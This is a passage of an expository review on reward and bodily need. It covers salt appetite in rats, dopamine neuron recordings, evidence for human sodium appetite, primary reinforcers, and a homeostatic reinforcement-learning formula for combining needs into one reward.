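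Dayan and Berridge base their explanation on the distinction between Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome whatever the animal does, and instrumental learning, in which it learns what its actions bring about. They propose that Pavlovian learning can also be model-based, though many theorists had assumed it was model-free. In their account, the lever makes the rat expect saltiness, the brain evaluates saltiness according to the body's current state, and the result makes the lever attractive.

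This need not involve anything like planning. In the simplest version, which goes back to Pavlov, the cue activates some of the brain's sensory circuits for the taste itself. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex could still revalue what they had learned about salt when they became sodium-depleted. The source of the new positive value remains unexplained, since the rat has only bad memories of the salt solution. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out a full algorithm.

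Lever pressing might still need incentive learning for either of two reasons. First, instrumental learning may take the value of an outcome from memories of consuming it. *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, a paper on the incentive-learning work, takes this view, and holds that bodily states affect Pavlovian motivation directly but affect the instrumental value of an outcome only through experience. Second, the rat may be able to work out the new value but be unsure of it in an unfamiliar state, so habit controls lever pressing until the rat tastes the outcome and becomes more certain. Pavlovian predictions may be less uncertain because they don't depend on whether an action will work.

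Responses to food cues can also change quickly. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a food cue triggered less dopamine release after rats had eaten their fill, without any further pairing of the cue with food. But those rats had been full many times before, so the result can't show how an animal responds to a state it has never experienced. Salt may also be an unusually favourable case. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, describe the need for sodium as one of the strongest drives known in animals, and a weaker need might not overcome a learned disgust.

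Steven Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* attributes salt's new value to the steering subsystem, the mostly innate part of the brain in his theory. The learning subsystem sends it a general prediction of how well things will go, along with many narrow predictions of bodily events, such as salt reaching the tongue. If the body is short of sodium and the learning subsystem predicts salt, a hardwired rule makes the steering subsystem treat whatever the animal is considering as good. A depleted rat makes the same prediction about the lever as before, but its steering subsystem responds differently. If Byrnes is right, evolution supplied the goal before the rat ever felt the need.

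He suggests that the narrow predictions fade rapidly with delay, distraction and intervening steps, while the general prediction fades much more slowly. The salt solution arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that presses a lever for food still has to walk to the tray and open the flap. Its prediction of food in the mouth is therefore weak when it presses the lever and strong when it reaches the flap.

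Byrnes illustrates this with a story about Anthony Dickinson, who ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning Dickinson was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes conceded that he had oversimplified. After the gagging, even the distant thought of watermelon would probably have made Dickinson feel sick, so some bodily predictions in people must reach further than Byrnes had proposed.

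A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas appears to contradict this account, because newly depleted rats pressed a lever more without any incentive learning. For some rats the lever had opened a door to salt water while plain water came free, and for others the reverse. Both groups pressed equally often, so they weren't using any knowledge that the lever produced salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage had come to predict salt, which made the rats keener on whatever they thought of doing. The result also suggests that rats need incentive learning even for salt when the reward is several steps away.

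He raises the possibility, which would undermine his own explanation, that the rats were occasionally slightly short of sodium while eating faintly salty food, and so learned that salt is good in that state. Something similar seems to happen with sugar water. Thirsty rats favour the lever for very dilute sugar water without special experience, perhaps because it tastes like the plain water they have drunk when thirsty all their lives. But that experience doesn't carry over to stronger sugar water, so it would be surprising if experience with faintly salty food carried over to a solution that had disgusted the rats at least 50 times.

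### What would tell the explanations apart

The lever in the Dead Sea experiment was a cue followed immediately by salt. In the incentive-learning experiments, the lever was something the rats had to press, and the reward took several more steps. To separate the type of learning from the distance to the reward, researchers could use the same salt solution and the same injections throughout and vary the two independently. Some rats would see a cue followed by salt at once, and others a cue followed by salt after a gap. Others would press a lever that delivered salt either directly into the mouth or at the far end of the cage. (Training would need a solution weak enough for rats to work for.)

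If Byrnes is right, a long enough gap before the salt arrives should prevent the instant change for cues as well as actions, and a press that delivers salt immediately should not need incentive learning. If what matters is whether the learning is Pavlovian or instrumental, the cue should become attractive despite the gap, and the press should need incentive learning even when salt follows immediately. The existing experiments on action sequences don't distinguish between these predictions, because Balleine and colleagues attribute the flexibility of the action nearest the reward to Pavlovian learning. Dayan and Berridge leave open whether Pavlovian revaluation can bridge a gap in time.

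An experiment with two levers, each predicting a different strength of salt solution, would test Zhang and colleagues' formula. If sodium depletion adds the same amount to the value of both solutions, the one the rats disliked less before should remain more attractive. If the brain instead re-evaluates the expected taste, the stronger solution could become more attractive because it supplies more sodium. Adding a lever that predicts quinine, and that rats avoid as strongly as a salt lever before depletion, would show whether depletion changes their response only to salt cues or makes them less wary of unpleasant tastes in general.

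Some versions of the model-based account would be hard to refute. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may blur an animal's expectation, for example from watermelon to juicy food in general. The animal might then keep seeking watermelon after it had become unpleasant, just as an animal acting from habit would. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test whether new information about other juicy foods changed the animal's behaviour.

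## Does dopamine report one kind of reward or several?

In the textbook account, the dopamine neurons of the midbrain all send the same reward prediction error, so the signal doesn't indicate whether the animal obtained water, salt or food. If this account is right, Robinson and Berridge's rats must have kept their memory of what the lever predicted somewhere other than in the dopamine signal.

Recordings of dopamine neurons could reveal at least three arrangements. The neurons might carry one common signal, with bodily need changing how strongly each reward affects it. They might carry separate signals, with some neurons responding to water and others to food. Or each neuron might respond to a mixture of rewards, in its own proportions.

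A recording that adds many neurons together can't distinguish these arrangements. Suppose an animal receives water and later food, and each reward makes a pair of neurons fire some extra spikes:

| Arrangement | Neuron A (water / food) | Neuron B (water / food) | Total (water / food) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common signal | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 8 / 8 |
| Separate signals | 8 / 0 | 0 / 8 | 8 / 8 |
| Mixtures | 6 / 2 | 2 / 6 | 8 / 8 |

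The total is always 8. Comparing the two neurons would show which reward the animal had received, unless they carried a common signal.

Much of the evidence comes from fibre photometry, in which an optical fibre in the brain collects light from a protein that glows more brightly when neurons are active or when dopamine is present. The fibre measures only the total light from everything near its tip, so photometry can show that a response depends on need, but not whether the same cells respond to different rewards.

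### Salt and water trade places

Verharen and colleagues used photometry to record from the ventral tegmental area of six rats. Three out of four drinks were sugar solution, and the rest were 1.8% salt solution. The same five-second tone came before every drink, so the rats couldn't tell which was coming. The researchers tested each rat twice, once with normal sodium and once one day after a furosemide injection.

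When the rats had enough sodium, a salt solution lowered the activity of their dopamine neurons below its resting level. When they were sodium-depleted, the same solution raised activity well above that level and more than sugar did. In a separate group of rats, depletion alone did not change the number of active cells in the area, as measured by Fos, so depletion had not simply made the whole system more active.

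Depletion also slightly reduced the response to sugar, although the rats licked for it as much as before. A single prediction error could explain this. Once salt had become good, the tone predicted a better drink on average, so sugar exceeded that expectation by less.

In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) gave mice single drops of water or salt solution while they were thirsty, then sodium-depleted, then thirsty again. When the mice were thirsty, water increased dopamine activity, while strong salt solution caused a brief rise followed by a drop below the resting level. When they were short of sodium, salt increased activity and water reduced it. The original pattern returned when they were thirsty again. Dopamine release changed in the same way in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives much of its dopamine from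 the ventral tegmental area.

The team reproduced this pattern with a model that computes one drive from water and sodium levels together, so a single number is enough to describe the total signal. This is weak evidence that the neurons carry only one number, because photometry produces a single trace whatever the individual cells are doing. The dopamine response also rose and fell with licking, so part of it may reflect movement.

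Need can also change the dopamine response to one food without changing it for all foods. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats have their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release in the accumbens fell for whichever one the rats had just filled up on, and it rose for sugar solution after they had filled up on food.

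### Tastes change at once, but cues may not

Salt can trigger dopamine release in rats the first time they are short of sodium. Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018), in *Parallels and Overlap*, describe an experiment from their laboratory on rats that had never tasted strong salt solution. Some had normal sodium, some were depleted, and some had been depleted but had since recovered. The researchers infused salt into the rats' mouths while an electrode measured dopamine in the accumbens from moment to moment. Dopamine rose only in the rats that were depleted at the time.

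Dopamine responded differently to cues for salt. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) reported that a cue triggered dopamine release only after rats had extensive experience of salt as something good. Rats that learned about the cue while their sodium levels were normal showed no dopamine response to it when they were later depleted. Rats trained while depleted did show a dopamine response, but only when they were depleted again at the test.

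This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine made the salt lever attractive in the Dead Sea experiment, where the rats had also known salt only as something disgusting. The rise in Fos in that experiment doesn't show whether dopamine was responsible, because Fos takes an hour or more to peak and also appears in cells that don't produce dopamine. The electrode in the later experiment detected only brief releases at one site, so dopamine may have acted more slowly or in another region. It's also possible that the rats didn't need dopamine to approach the lever.

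### Dopamine after the water bottle has gone

The quick dopamine response to salt begins on the tongue. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, note that amiloride, a drug that blocks the sodium taste receptor, abolishes the response when applied to a sodium-depleted rat's tongue. Depleted rats also like lithium chloride as much as table salt because it stimulates the same taste fibres, although it does not restore their sodium. Taste therefore only predicts what a drink will do for the body.

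Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, looked for a response to the benefit itself. They implanted a tiny lens above the ventral tegmental area of mice, which let them film individual dopamine neurons. Thirsty mice drank water for five minutes, and 22% of the neurons became active in time with their licking. The researchers then removed the bottle. About ten minutes after the mice had begun to drink, a second wave of activity started in 39% of the neurons. When mice drank a salt solution that ultimately dehydrates them, the response to licking occurred but the second wave did not.

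This later response did not require taste. When the researchers pumped water straight into the stomach, many of the neurons became active about 14 minutes after the infusion began and stayed active for half an hour. The response was smaller in mice that had not been thirsty.

The neurons responded to the concentration of the blood. Injecting water into the abdomen increased their activity, and injecting concentrated salt reduced it. Mannitol, which makes blood more concentrated without adding sodium, had the same effect as salt. Substances that lowered blood volume or blood pressure had much less effect. The neurons would therefore respond little to a loss of water and salt together.

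Liquid food in the stomach activated different neurons than water did, about 10% of neurons during the infusion and 13% afterwards. How strongly a neuron responded to water did not predict how strongly it responded to food. But neurons that responded to water in the stomach also tended to respond to water injected into the abdomen, so the method could detect such relationships.

These results are hard to reconcile with a common signal, but they don't show that each neuron serves only one need. If 39% of neurons responded to water and 13% to food, and the two responses were independent, about 5% would respond to both. If no neuron could respond to both, a strong response to one would usually go with a weak response to the other, and the correlation would be negative. The lack of a correlation is therefore compatible with either independent mixtures or separate groups.

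Grove and colleagues also measured dopamine release at seven sites. The taste of food or water triggered release at many of them, including the accumbens. When water reached the gut, several regions responded, but the accumbens did not. Food in the gut triggered release mainly in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about flavours. Water that had entered the blood caused prolonged release in the ventral tegmental area and also increased release in the dorsal striatum. Photometry averages the signal at each site, but the differences between sites still show that dopamine neurons do not send the same signal everywhere. An experiment confined to the accumbens could therefore miss most of the response to rehydration.

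Dopamine could carry more than one reward signal without carrying a separate one for each need. Hsu and colleagues describe work on sweetness and calories. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, increased dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens. It increased dopamine in the dorsal striatum only when glucose entered the stomach at the same time. When the researchers paired glucose in the stomach with a bitter taste, dopamine rose only in the dorsal striatum. The two regions thus responded differently to taste and nourishment, both of which bear on hunger.

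### Learning what a flavour does for the body

Grove and colleagues then tested whether the delayed dopamine response helps mice learn. They gave mice two drinks with different flavours, neither of which indicated whether the drink would relieve thirst. Each lick of one drink triggered a pump that sent the same volume of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other sent salt solution. After three one-hour sessions with each drink, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water, even though the pump was off during the test.

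In a second version, the mice could drink for only ten minutes. For the next 50 minutes, the researchers used light to silence the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. These mice did not learn a preference, but control mice did. The neurons could respond to the taste while the mice drank, so the later activity must have been necessary for learning.

However, the light silenced every type of dopamine neuron, including those that respond to food. The experiment shows that delayed dopamine activity matters, but it can't show that learning about water depends on neurons specific to water. To test that, researchers would have to silence only the neurons that respond to rehydration and then check whether the mice could still learn about food.

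### The same neurons respond to food and water cues

Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, obtained a very different result with sounds. They trained 11 mice with two tones, one signaling that a nose poke into one port could earn a food pellet and the other that water was available from a second port. Hungry mice completed 68% of the food trials and 29% of the water trials. Thirsty mice completed 70% of the water trials and 28% of the food trials.

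Photometry showed a similar preference. In thirsty mice, the dopamine signal peaked at 8.4 standard deviations for the water tone and 4.4 for the food tone. In hungry mice, it peaked at 7.6 for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone. These totals could have come from two groups of neurons, each sensitive to a different need.

The researchers filmed individual neurons and found that most responded to both tones (62% of 69 neurons in thirsty mice and 72% of 84 in hungry mice). Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other.

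That tendency explained only 25 to 30% of the variation between neurons. Some of the rest must be measurement noise, but some could come from neurons that respond to food and water in different proportions. (Work on the reward-bases model included a reanalysis of recordings from monkey dopamine neurons to look for this kind of variation.) The camera's view shifted between days, so the researchers couldn't follow individual neurons from hunger to thirst or tell whether hunger increases every neuron's response to the food tone by the same proportion or affects some neurons far more than others.

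When thirsty mice received a food pellet, their dopamine neurons responded as strongly as they did to water. This finding does not fit a simple rule that need amplifies the matching reward. But the mice received food only on trials when they had gone to the food port, and they may have wanted food most on those trials.

Brief responses to cues thus look mostly like a common signal that depends on need, while the slower responses to water and food inside the body involve largely different neurons. Both kinds of response could mix common and separate signals. An animal could still learn different things about salt and water from a common signal, because dopamine helps to strengthen or weaken connections between neurons, and the two tastes activate different connections.

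### How hunger singles out food

Depriving a mouse of food changes its weight and hormones as well as its appetite. To isolate the effect of hunger, Mamaligas and colleagues artificially activated AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal lacks food and make it eat. In well-fed mice, this raised the average response to the food tone from 2.4 to about 6.1 but did not significantly change the response to the water tone. The response to the food tone was larger than in mice that had gone without food overnight.

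Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that activating AgRP neurons did not raise the overall level of dopamine in the accumbens when no food was present. The mice's usual food then triggered much more dopamine than normal. The response to a plastic tube did not increase, and the response to cocaine fell. Hunger also did little to increase the response to unfamiliar food. Chocolate-flavoured pellets produced a modest response at first and a much larger one once the mice had eaten them before.

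The same study found that AgRP activity roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching dopamine neurons. This is puzzling because less inhibition should make the neurons respond more to everything, including cocaine. Bacharach and colleagues consider two explanations. AgRP neurons might affect only a group of dopamine neurons that respond to food, or they might strengthen the food-related signals that reach neurons with broader responses. Most neurons that responded to the food tone also responded to the water tone, which favours the second explanation for cues. Mamaligas and colleagues suggest that hunger acts on the incoming axons or at an earlier stage of sensory processing.

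Thirst seems to work in a similar way. When Grove and colleagues activated thirst-promoting neurons in the subfornical organ of mice, dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area barely responded at first, but they responded more strongly than usual once the mice received water. The water signal came through the lateral hypothalamus, and silencing inhibitory neurons there blocked it. One pathway therefore signals rehydration, and another adjusts how strongly dopamine neurons respond to it.

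### Salt appetite without dopamine

Recordings alone can't show whether an appetite depends on dopamine. Verharen and colleagues infused flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, into the accumbens of six rats. The rats drank less water, but after sodium depletion they drank as much salt solution with the drug as without it. Bacharach and colleagues found that the same drug reduced eating triggered by AgRP neurons in mice. Silencing the mice's dopamine neurons for about five minutes as food arrived also reduced how much they ate over the next half hour, but silencing them ten minutes later had no effect.

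When Bazzino and colleagues gave sodium-depleted rats infusions of salt that satisfied their appetite, the dopamine response in the accumbens dropped sharply just before the eager behaviour stopped. Both changes came only after the rats had received enough sodium to replace what depletion typically removes. The researchers located the change in each rat separately. Averaging across rats could have made sudden drops at different times look like a gradual decline.

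The order of events suggests that the fall in dopamine might have ended the eager behaviour, but both changes could equally have followed from an earlier signal that the shortage was over. The flupenthixol result also makes it less likely that the appetite depends on dopamine in the accumbens. Verharen and colleagues suggest that salt is so important for survival that several brain systems can support the appetite for it. They also point out that their rats could drink salt without working for it or learning anything new, and dopamine in the accumbens seems to matter most when an animal has to do either. Repeating the experiment with rats that had to press a lever many times for each drink would show whether the appetite survives the drug when the rats have to work for salt.

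## How much of this has been shown in people?

Studies of people depend mainly on self-reports, measurements of how much people eat and drink, and brain scans that track blood flow. Researchers can't image single dopamine neurons in healthy people through an implanted lens, or destroy a few hundred of their brainstem cells to see whether they stop wanting salt. The available methods are good enough to show that thirst makes water more rewarding. The human evidence on salt is much weaker, and some researchers doubt that people have a true sodium appetite at all.

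### When water stops being pleasant

Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017), in *From Thirst to Satiety*, asked 24 young adults to go without drinking for seven hours, then gave them fifty 10 ml sips of water through a tube while they lay in a scanner. After each sip, the volunteers rated their thirst and the pleasantness of the water from 1 to 7. Average pleasantness fell from 5.8 over the first ten sips to 3.0 over the last ten, and thirst fell from 5.5 to 2.3, while hunger hardly changed.

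The volunteers might just have been bored after fifty identical sips, though, and they couldn't report dislike because the bottom of the scale meant "not pleasant". According to Live Science's *Feeling Thirsty?*, the 20 people in *Regional brain responses associated with drinking water during thirst* (Saker, Egan and colleagues, 2014) cycled for an hour, drank in the scanner until they had quenched their thirst, and then kept drinking during a second scan. The water became unpleasant and eventually aversive, which boredom alone would hardly explain. *Overdrinking, swallowing inhibition, and regional brain responses prior to swallowing* (Saker, Egan and colleagues, 2016) later found that people rated swallowing as taking three times as much effort once they had drunk too much. Sweetening the water with 8% sugar made almost no difference.

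The scans are harder to interpret than the ratings. In the 2014 experiment, the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex were active during pleasant drinking, while other regions, including the insula and amygdala, were active during aversive drinking. Becker and colleagues found that the response to water in the mouth shrank in the anterior midcingulate cortex and the right posterior insula as people drank. But their volunteers' ratings of thirst and pleasantness fell almost perfectly together (a correlation of 0.98), so the scans can't show whether activity in these regions tracks the need for water or the pleasure of drinking it.

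Some of the results also conflict. The 2014 study found more activity in the motor cortex when people drank too much than when they drank out of thirst. Saker, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of anterior midcingulate cortex on drinking behavior during thirst*, compared the same two conditions while people held water in their mouths and swallowed it. They found more activity in motor areas when people were thirsty, and no region that was more active after overdrinking. The review *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* covers ten studies in which researchers made people thirsty with salt infusions, exercise or a period without fluids. The active regions differed considerably across the studies. The review suggests the brain handles different kinds of dehydration in different ways. That would fit the separate sensors for concentration and volume in animals, but differences in method could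 also explain the disagreement.

Human thirst seems to start from the same signal as an animal's. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers infused salt into volunteers' blood. This concentrated the blood and made the volunteers very thirsty, and activity in the anterior cingulate rose with the sodium level. The sensors are harder to study. In animals they lie in the lamina terminalis, a thin sheet of tissue that contains the SFO and OVLT. *Cortical activation and lamina terminalis functional connectivity during thirst and drinking* examined this area in 15 people who had sweated during exercise. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* proposes that the median preoptic nucleus, another part of this sheet, detects the need for water, and that several large brain networks then turn it into an intention to drink. This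 model rests on correlations between regions, which are weak evidence about which region drives which.

A person's need can affect her behaviour without her noticing. Berridge describes an experiment in which volunteers saw happy or angry faces for too short a time to be aware of them. After happy faces, thirsty volunteers poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered more money for it, though they reported no change in mood. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither affected people who weren't thirsty. Researchers have often struggled to reproduce effects of subliminal images, so this result needs some caution, but it suggests that ratings may miss part of what makes a drink attractive.

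### Cabanac's experiments on pleasure

The drop in water's pleasantness is another example of alliesthesia, the effect of bodily state on how pleasant something feels. The French physiologist Michel Cabanac introduced the term around 1970 to describe the results of his experiments on temperature and taste.

In the temperature experiments, Cabanac used a bath to warm or cool a volunteer's whole body, then had the volunteer dip one hand into water of a different temperature. People whose core temperature had dropped enjoyed warm water on the hand and disliked cold water. Overheated people had the opposite preference. The pleasure therefore depended on both the water's temperature and what the water would do for the body.

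He found something similar with sugar. People who repeatedly tasted a sweet solution and spat it out went on enjoying it, but people who swallowed it came to find it unpleasant. Sugar delivered to the stomach through a tube also made the taste unpleasant. Those who spat the solution out had tasted it just as often, so they provide a control for boredom that Becker's experiment lacked.

These results are a good human parallel to the way need changes an animal's response to a taste. They don't address the harder problem that the Dead Sea experiment posed, because every adult has been cold, hot, hungry and full many times. Volunteers might have learned long ago how good warm water feels when they're cold. Researchers would have to look at something like salt to find a need that a person has never felt.

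### People deprived of salt

In the 1930s, the British physician Robert McCance set out to produce a pure salt deficiency in healthy volunteers, including himself. They ate a diet without salt, could drink as much water as they liked, and sweated in hot-air baths. Gizmodo adds that their vegetables were boiled three times and that assistants sponged up the sweat. In *Experimental Sodium Chloride Deficiency in Man*, McCance (1936) estimates that the regime removed at least 25 to 30% of the salt in the fluid outside their cells.

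All three people in his account became ill, with weakness and a disturbed sense of taste, and the two men had frequent cramps. McCance found going up two flights of stairs a serious undertaking, and fried onions tasted to him only of nauseating, greasy sweetness. Yet the three differed in what they wanted:

- R.B.N. longed for salt and often fell asleep thinking about it.
- McCance (R.A.M.) felt no specific craving, and found it hard to believe that salt would make him feel better at once.
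- E., the only woman, thought she was thirsty. She drank freely and got no relief.

E. seems to have mistaken the effects of salt loss for a need for water. Half an hour after she ate 15 grams of salt with some food, and before she drank anything, her sense of taste returned and she said the salt had quenched her thirst. An almost unbearable thirst came on later, and only a great deal of water relieved it. She may still have been right that she was thirsty before she ate the salt, because the deprivation reduced the volunteers' blood volume, and in animals low volume causes thirst as well as sodium appetite.

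A rat in the same condition would have sought out salt immediately. Only one of the three people clearly wanted it, and he knew the experiment had depleted him of salt. E.'s shortage was milder than the men's, so she may not have been depleted enough to develop an appetite, but three volunteers are too few to tell.

The most famous human case is a boy whom Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter described in 1940. His adrenal glands did not work properly. From about the age of one he licked the salt off crackers and asked for more, and he later ate salt on its own. When he was three and a half, his parents took him to hospital for another reason. The hospital gave him an ordinary diet, and he died about a week later. He had apparently been keeping himself alive by eating salt, as Richter's rats had.

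Doctors still see occasional cases that look similar. *A Case of Severe Hyponatremia in a Patient With Primary Adrenal Insufficiency* describes a 58-year-old woman whose blood sodium was 109 millimoles per litre (the normal range is 135 to 145). She remembered an unusually strong craving for pickles for several weeks before her other symptoms began. But pickles are sour as well as salty, so she may not have been craving the salt, and doctors are more likely to write up a patient who had such a craving than one who didn't.

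Dialysis offers a more systematic test, because each treatment removes sodium from the patient's body. *The role of intra- and interdialytic sodium balance and restriction* summarises a study by Micah Leshem and a colleague, who asked patients before treatment and again 24 hours afterwards how salty they liked their soup. They preferred saltier soup the second time. Leshem and his colleague suggest that people respond to a loss of sodium, but only after a delay, which would match the slow onset of sodium appetite in animals. However, dialysis also removes water, potassium and waste products, any of which might change how soup tastes.

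### The dispute over human sodium appetite

Leshem is the main critic of the idea that people seek salt because they need it. In *Salt need needs investigation*, Leshem (2020) argues that no reliable study has found that people short of salt spontaneously want it. He finds McCance's experiment, the case of the boy and a 1990 study of sodium-depleted volunteers unconvincing on this point, but treats some of his own later work as a possible exception.

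Leshem concludes that "humans seek salt to please their palate, but not to save their life". He points out that a sodium-deficient animal will lick rock salt and can recognise sodium in any mineral form. People seldom eat pure salt and dislike salty water, but they enjoy soup that is just as salty. He also notes that people can die from a lack of sodium even when salt is within easy reach.

The deaths are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of his examples are athletes, whose blood sodium can fall from drinking too much as well as from sweating. An athlete who drinks too much has diluted blood but may have plenty of fluid outside her cells. Dilute blood alone doesn't make animals seek salt, so there is little reason to expect it to make her crave salt.

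Ordinary diets provide no better test, because people eat far more salt than they need. Leshem puts the requirement at about 500 milligrams of sodium a day (1.3 grams of salt). The Institute of Medicine's *Taste and Flavor Roles of Sodium in Foods* (2010) describes an experiment in which volunteers initially got about 3,100 milligrams a day from their food, roughly six times the requirement. Over 13 weeks, the researchers reduced this to 1,600 milligrams and let the volunteers use a salt shaker freely. The volunteers put back less than 20% of the sodium the researchers had removed, so they were evidently not defending their usual intake. But they were never short of sodium, so the experiment can't show what they would have done if they had been.

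People who eat less salt for long enough come to prefer less salty food. In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982), young adults followed a low-sodium diet for five months, and the saltiness they liked best in soup and crackers fell, but it did not fall in people who ate as usual. A need for sodium should have made the dieters prefer saltier food, but their kidneys could probably conserve enough sodium to prevent such a need.

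Gasparini and colleagues think most people will never reach the aldosterone levels that produce sodium appetite in animals. A response this rare is hard to study, which may be why reviewers disagree so much about it. Mattes (1997), in *The taste for salt in humans*, accepts a specific appetite for sodium only in severe, prolonged depletion. *Gut Microbiota as a Mediator of Dietary Salt Effects on Blood Pressure* states as fact that a fall in sodium makes people crave salt.

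Gasparini and colleagues also found HSD2 neurons in human brains examined after death. In mice, aldosterone-induced salt appetite depends on these cells. The human neurons were in the same part of the brainstem and had a similar shape. The researchers counted 617, 1,003 and 1,252 of them in three brains, on average about four times as many as in a mouse. Dead tissue can't show what the cells do, and nobody has shown that they become active when a person is short of sodium or that their activity makes anyone want salt.

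People whose bodies make too much aldosterone occasionally report salt cravings, and among them, those with a tumour that produces the hormone eat the most sodium. These patients already retain too much sodium, which hints that aldosterone may make people eat salt even when they don't need it.

### Liking salt without needing it

People who get enough salt still add it to their food, and the effects of a severe shortage can't explain why. The Institute of Medicine calls this liking "salt preference" to distinguish it from salt need. Newborn babies are indifferent to salt or reject it, and they begin to prefer salty water to plain water at about four to six months. The change might come from learning, or from taste cells that mature after birth, as they do in rodents. If the taste cells are responsible, salt is a primary reinforcer that takes a few months to appear.

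Losing sodium early in life may have a lasting effect on the appetite for salt. Leshem reports that children who had lower blood sodium as newborns tend to eat more sodium years later, and that teenagers like salt more if their mothers had severe morning sickness or if they themselves vomited a lot as infants. Some of the newborns received extra sodium through a drip, so they could not have learned to associate its taste with feeling better. The studies were small, with 41 children in one and 50 in another, and families that eat a lot of salt may differ in other ways.

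Leshem thinks that adults can also learn to like salt because it relieves some discomfort. Children with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited disease that can make the body waste sodium, often prefer salt to their medication, perhaps because salt makes them feel better sooner. The boy in Wilkins and Richter's report might also have learned that salt made him feel better. His craving would then be an example of incentive learning, not of the instant change that Robinson and Berridge saw in rats. A hill walker might like salty broth at the end of a hot day for the same reason.

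To settle the matter, researchers would have to deplete volunteers of sodium without telling them what they were losing, then offer them foods that differed only in the mineral salts they contained. McCance's experiment made his volunteers so ill that repeating it would need careful justification.

### Other candidates

For the remaining human reinforcers, the best evidence that a reward is unlearned usually comes from newborns, who have had little time to learn. But tests on newborns can miss unlearned rewards that appear later, which may include salt.

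There is strong evidence that people like sweetness without having to learn to. In the 1970s, Jacob Steiner put drops of various solutions on the tongues of newborns before their first feed. Sweet drops made them relax their faces and suck, while bitter drops made them grimace. Most liking for particular foods develops later and depends heavily on experience, as when people learn to like coffee.

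The evidence that pain works as a punishment is at least as strong. Newborns cry when a nurse pricks their heel for a blood test. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and as children they often bite their tongues and burn themselves badly. Seeing the damage evidently doesn't teach them to be careful the way pain would.

Warmth and touch are probably unlearned reinforcers too, but their effects are hard to separate in babies. Newborns cry less when they lie against their mother's skin than in a cot, but the mother supplies warmth, touch and a familiar smell together. Evidence for touch in particular comes from a type of nerve fibre in hairy skin that responds most strongly to slow stroking, at roughly 1 to 10 centimetres per second, the same speeds that adults rate as most pleasant. This match suggests that the body has a dedicated sense for gentle touch, although adults have had years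 to associate such touch with affection.

It is harder to show that company is a primary reinforcer. In a 2020 experiment, Livia Tomova and colleagues had 40 adults spend ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. A midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons responded more to pictures of people socialising after the day alone, and more to pictures of food after the day without food. Loneliness thus behaved rather like hunger, but cues for learned rewards such as money can also activate this region, so the response doesn't show that the reward is unlearned. Newborns will turn to follow a pattern that looks like a face, so people seem to have an unlearned interest in faces, but that doesn't establish that company is rewarding in itself. Babies get their food, warmth and touch from other people, so a baby who found only those things rewarding would soon learn to want company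 as well.

Of the proposed primary reinforcers, curiosity has the weakest evidence in people. Adults will wait, or give up tokens they have earned, to find out the answer to a trivia question. Trivia is a better test than most kinds of information because the answers are almost useless, but adults have learned over their lives that knowledge is useful, so their curiosity could be learned too. Newborns, who have had little chance to benefit from knowledge, look longer at a new pattern than at one they have already seen. But looking takes almost no effort, so it is a poor measure of how rewarding the new pattern is.

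## Can many needs be combined into one reward?

An animal short of both water and salt can swallow only one thing at a time, so its needs have to be combined somewhere before it acts. They may be combined before the learning system receives any reward, an idea Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In their theory, the brain tracks how far the body as a whole is from its set points, and an outcome is rewarding if it shortens that distance. They gave Hull's drive an exact formula and used the resulting reward to train an ordinary reinforcement learner.

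### Drive as a distance

Picture a map on which the east–west position shows the body's water and the north–south position shows its salt. The set point is one spot on the map, and the body's present state is another. Drive, D, is the distance between them. With two needs, Pythagoras's theorem gives it:

D = √(water gap² + salt gap²)

reward = D before the outcome − D after it

Suppose a rat lacks 3 units of water and 4 units of salt. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. If it drinks 3 units of water, only the salt gap is left, so its drive falls to 4 and its reward is 1. A rat that lacks 3 units of water but has enough salt starts with a drive of 3. The same drink reduces its drive to zero, so its reward is 3.

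Rewards can also be negative. A rat with no needs that swallows 1 unit of salt moves away from its set point, so its drive rises from 0 to 1 and its reward is −1. If it were short of 4 units of salt and nothing else, the same amount would give a reward of +1. The reversal in how salt tastes therefore needs no special rule. Taking in too much of something the rat needs can also produce a negative reward. A rat short of 3 units of water that takes in 8 ends up 5 units over, and its reward is −2.

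For a small sip, the reward is close to a weighted sum of what the sip contains, where each need's weight is its gap divided by the total drive. In the first example, the weights are 3/5 for water and 4/5 for salt, so a tenth of a unit of water gives a reward of about 0.06. Because each weight depends on all the needs, no fixed weighted sum of a water reward and a salt reward would give the same results.

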